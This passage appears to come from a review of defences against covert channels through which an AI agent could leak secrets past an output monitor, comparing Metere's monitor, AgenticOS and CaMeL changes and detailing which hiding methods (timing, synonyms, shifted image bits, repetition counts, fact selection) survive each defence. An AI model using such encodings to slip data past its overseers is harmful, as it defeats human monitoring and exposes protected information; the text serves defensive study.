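Here r and c are the numbers of values a hidden bit and a recovered bit can take, normally two each, and N is the number of bits in the sample. With 1,000 bits, the correction is about 0.0007 bits. He counted any negative result as zero. The table shows how much the monitor reduced each channel.

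| Channel | Default (%) | All stages active (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters (three kinds) | 100 | 100 |
| Look-alike letters | 100 | 100 |
| Field order | 100 | 100 |
| Spacing | 0 | 100 |
| Repeated punctuation | 0 | 100 |
| Synonyms | 0 | 100 |
| Base64 blocks | 0 | 100 |
| Timing | Not measured | 100 |
| Mean, as reported | 60.2 | 100 |

Metere says the mean covers eleven channels, but he lists only nine default results, and their mean is 55.6%. An average is the wrong measure of safety here because an attacker needs only one open channel, and the default setting leaves four open. The monitor logged every use of those four, so someone reading the log could respond, but only after the data had left.

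When Metere rounded send times without pacing them, about a fifth of the timing channel remained. Pacing, which keeps messages at least a fixed interval apart, reduced it to zero. In that test, the attacker sent messages so fast that the interval determined when each one was released. A slower attacker would leave some slots empty, and pacing doesn't hide those gaps unless filler messages occupy them.

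A result of zero therefore means that Metere's decoder recovered nothing from Metere's encoder. A better decoder might recover something from the same output, and a different encoder might avoid the stage that defeated the first one. In his image tests, one setting completely blocked data hidden in the lowest bit of each colour value, but an attacker who moved the data up one bit recovered all of it. Metere strengthened the default to stop both attacks, and he accepts that moving the data up one more bit would work again. He reports no similar test of an adapted attack on text, such as a code based on synonyms that the scrambler does not know.

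In the tests, a cancelled message also counts as carrying no information, because the decoder receives nothing. But anyone expecting the message will notice that it is missing. Metere concedes this one bit, and a patient attacker can collect another at every opportunity. The "zero residual" claim therefore covers the content and spacing of messages, but not whether they appear.

Metere lists message size as a channel but gives no figure for it, and none of the ten stages pads messages. The results also don't show how often the full setting changed, delayed or cancelled ordinary messages, so we don't know how much disruption accompanied the results in the 100% column.

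Metere, the paper's only author, designed the defence, the attacks and the scoring, and he works for Enclawed, whose product contains the monitor. Some of the results are convincing anyway, since deleting an invisible character destroys anything it carried. The results for timing and wording depend more on which attacks he chose, and they need testing by people who want the monitor to fail. Metere invites readers to add their own encoders to his benchmark, which would make such tests easier.

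### Fixed templates and structured errors

Other designers propose stricter uniformity but have not tested it. In AgenticOS, an operating-system design by Zhao and colleagues, agents cannot send raw data. They submit structured requests, which a gateway carries out. The system groups outgoing requests into fixed time windows, and the gateway sends results in fixed-size blocks, filling unused space with random data. For highly sensitive work, messages must follow a template or choose from a fixed list of values. Rate limits and budgets restrict any remaining leakage.

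AgenticOS deals with output length, which Metere's tests don't cover, and its templates remove more variation than cleaning up free text does. But Zhao and colleagues present it as a conceptual design and report no experiments. They say covert channels cannot be eliminated completely and that waiting for fixed windows may slow agents down.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose changes to CaMeL, which runs each plan as a program. They consider three leaks:

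- A program may repeat a harmless web request a secret number of times. Tallam and Miller would cap the number of repetitions, combine the requests into one, or block actions inside such a loop unless the user confirms them.
- A program may fail only when a secret has a certain value. They would return success and failure in the same structured format and make both take the same steps and the same time.
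- A program may take longer for some secrets than for others. They would extend sensitive operations to their longest possible running time and run tool calls in a fixed order at fixed times.

Each proposal has gaps. A cap of seven repetitions still leaves eight possible counts, which can carry three bits. A combined request may reveal the count through its size. A call to a language model has no natural maximum running time, so the program must choose a cut-off and treat a task that exceeds it like any other. Tallam and Miller believe their changes would suppress the most practical side channels, but have not tested this.

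The table compares the designs. A dash means that the design does not address that feature.

| Design | Formatting | Length | Timing | Whether a message appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metere's monitor | Standard form | – | Pacing, random delay | Optional filler | The designer's own tests, without length or filler |
| Zhao and colleagues' AgenticOS | Templates | Fixed-size blocks | Fixed windows | Rate limits | None |
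| Tallam and Miller's changes to CaMeL | Structured errors | – | Longest-case padding, fixed schedule | Caps on repetition | None |
| Zhang and colleagues' mitigator | – | – | Predicted release times | – | Mathematical bound and a web test |
| Blaabjerg and Askarov's SELENE | – | Fixed-size packets | Scheduled sending | Dummy packets | Mathematical proof |

### Why wording and facts are the hardest part

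Replacing a word can change what a message means, unlike removing an extra space. Metere's semantic scrambler reduces each group of equivalent expressions to one, so the agent can no longer signal by writing "purchase" instead of "buy". He tested it against four codes: two based on synonyms, one on contractions and one on the choice between active and passive sentences. In 40 trials of each code, the decoder recovered nearly all the hidden data without the scrambler and did no better than chance with it.

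A fixed list can only cover the choices its designer thought of. It can also remove distinctions that readers need, since words that are interchangeable in a chat may have different meanings in a contract. The language-model scrambler rewrites the whole message, which would also disrupt signals in sentence structure and tone. Metere argues that it must be stronger than the fixed list, but he left it out of his tests because its output varies from run to run. The scrambler also adds cost and delay, and text in the message could hijack the rewriting model. If that model is unavailable, the monitor sends the original wording.

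Even a perfect rewrite doesn't change which facts the assistant chose to include. If Ana asks for the three most important points from a ten-point public document, the assistant can choose among 120 possible selections, so its choice can carry up to 6.9 bits. The program can sort the three points so that their order reveals nothing, and a model can rephrase each one, but the same three points still reach Cara. Replacing them with a standard selection would remove the signal, but also the judgement Ana wanted from the assistant. Zhao and colleagues include this kind of choice among the channels that AgenticOS cannot eliminate.

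An honest assistant can also leak the secret. After reading the closure file, it may warn Cara that arrangements could change, and a faithful paraphrase will keep the warning. A template such as "Desks to book: 12" has no place for a warning, but the number can still reveal the secret if the file influenced the assistant's choice. The program therefore has to calculate the number from information that Cara is allowed to read, such as the current size of her team.

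A template works for routine questions with short answers. If Cara asks how to arrange the desks, or why the number is lower than last year's, the assistant has to write freely. The office can then either have it answer without access to the closure file, as in the separate run for each audience, or accept that what it chooses to mention may depend on what it has read.
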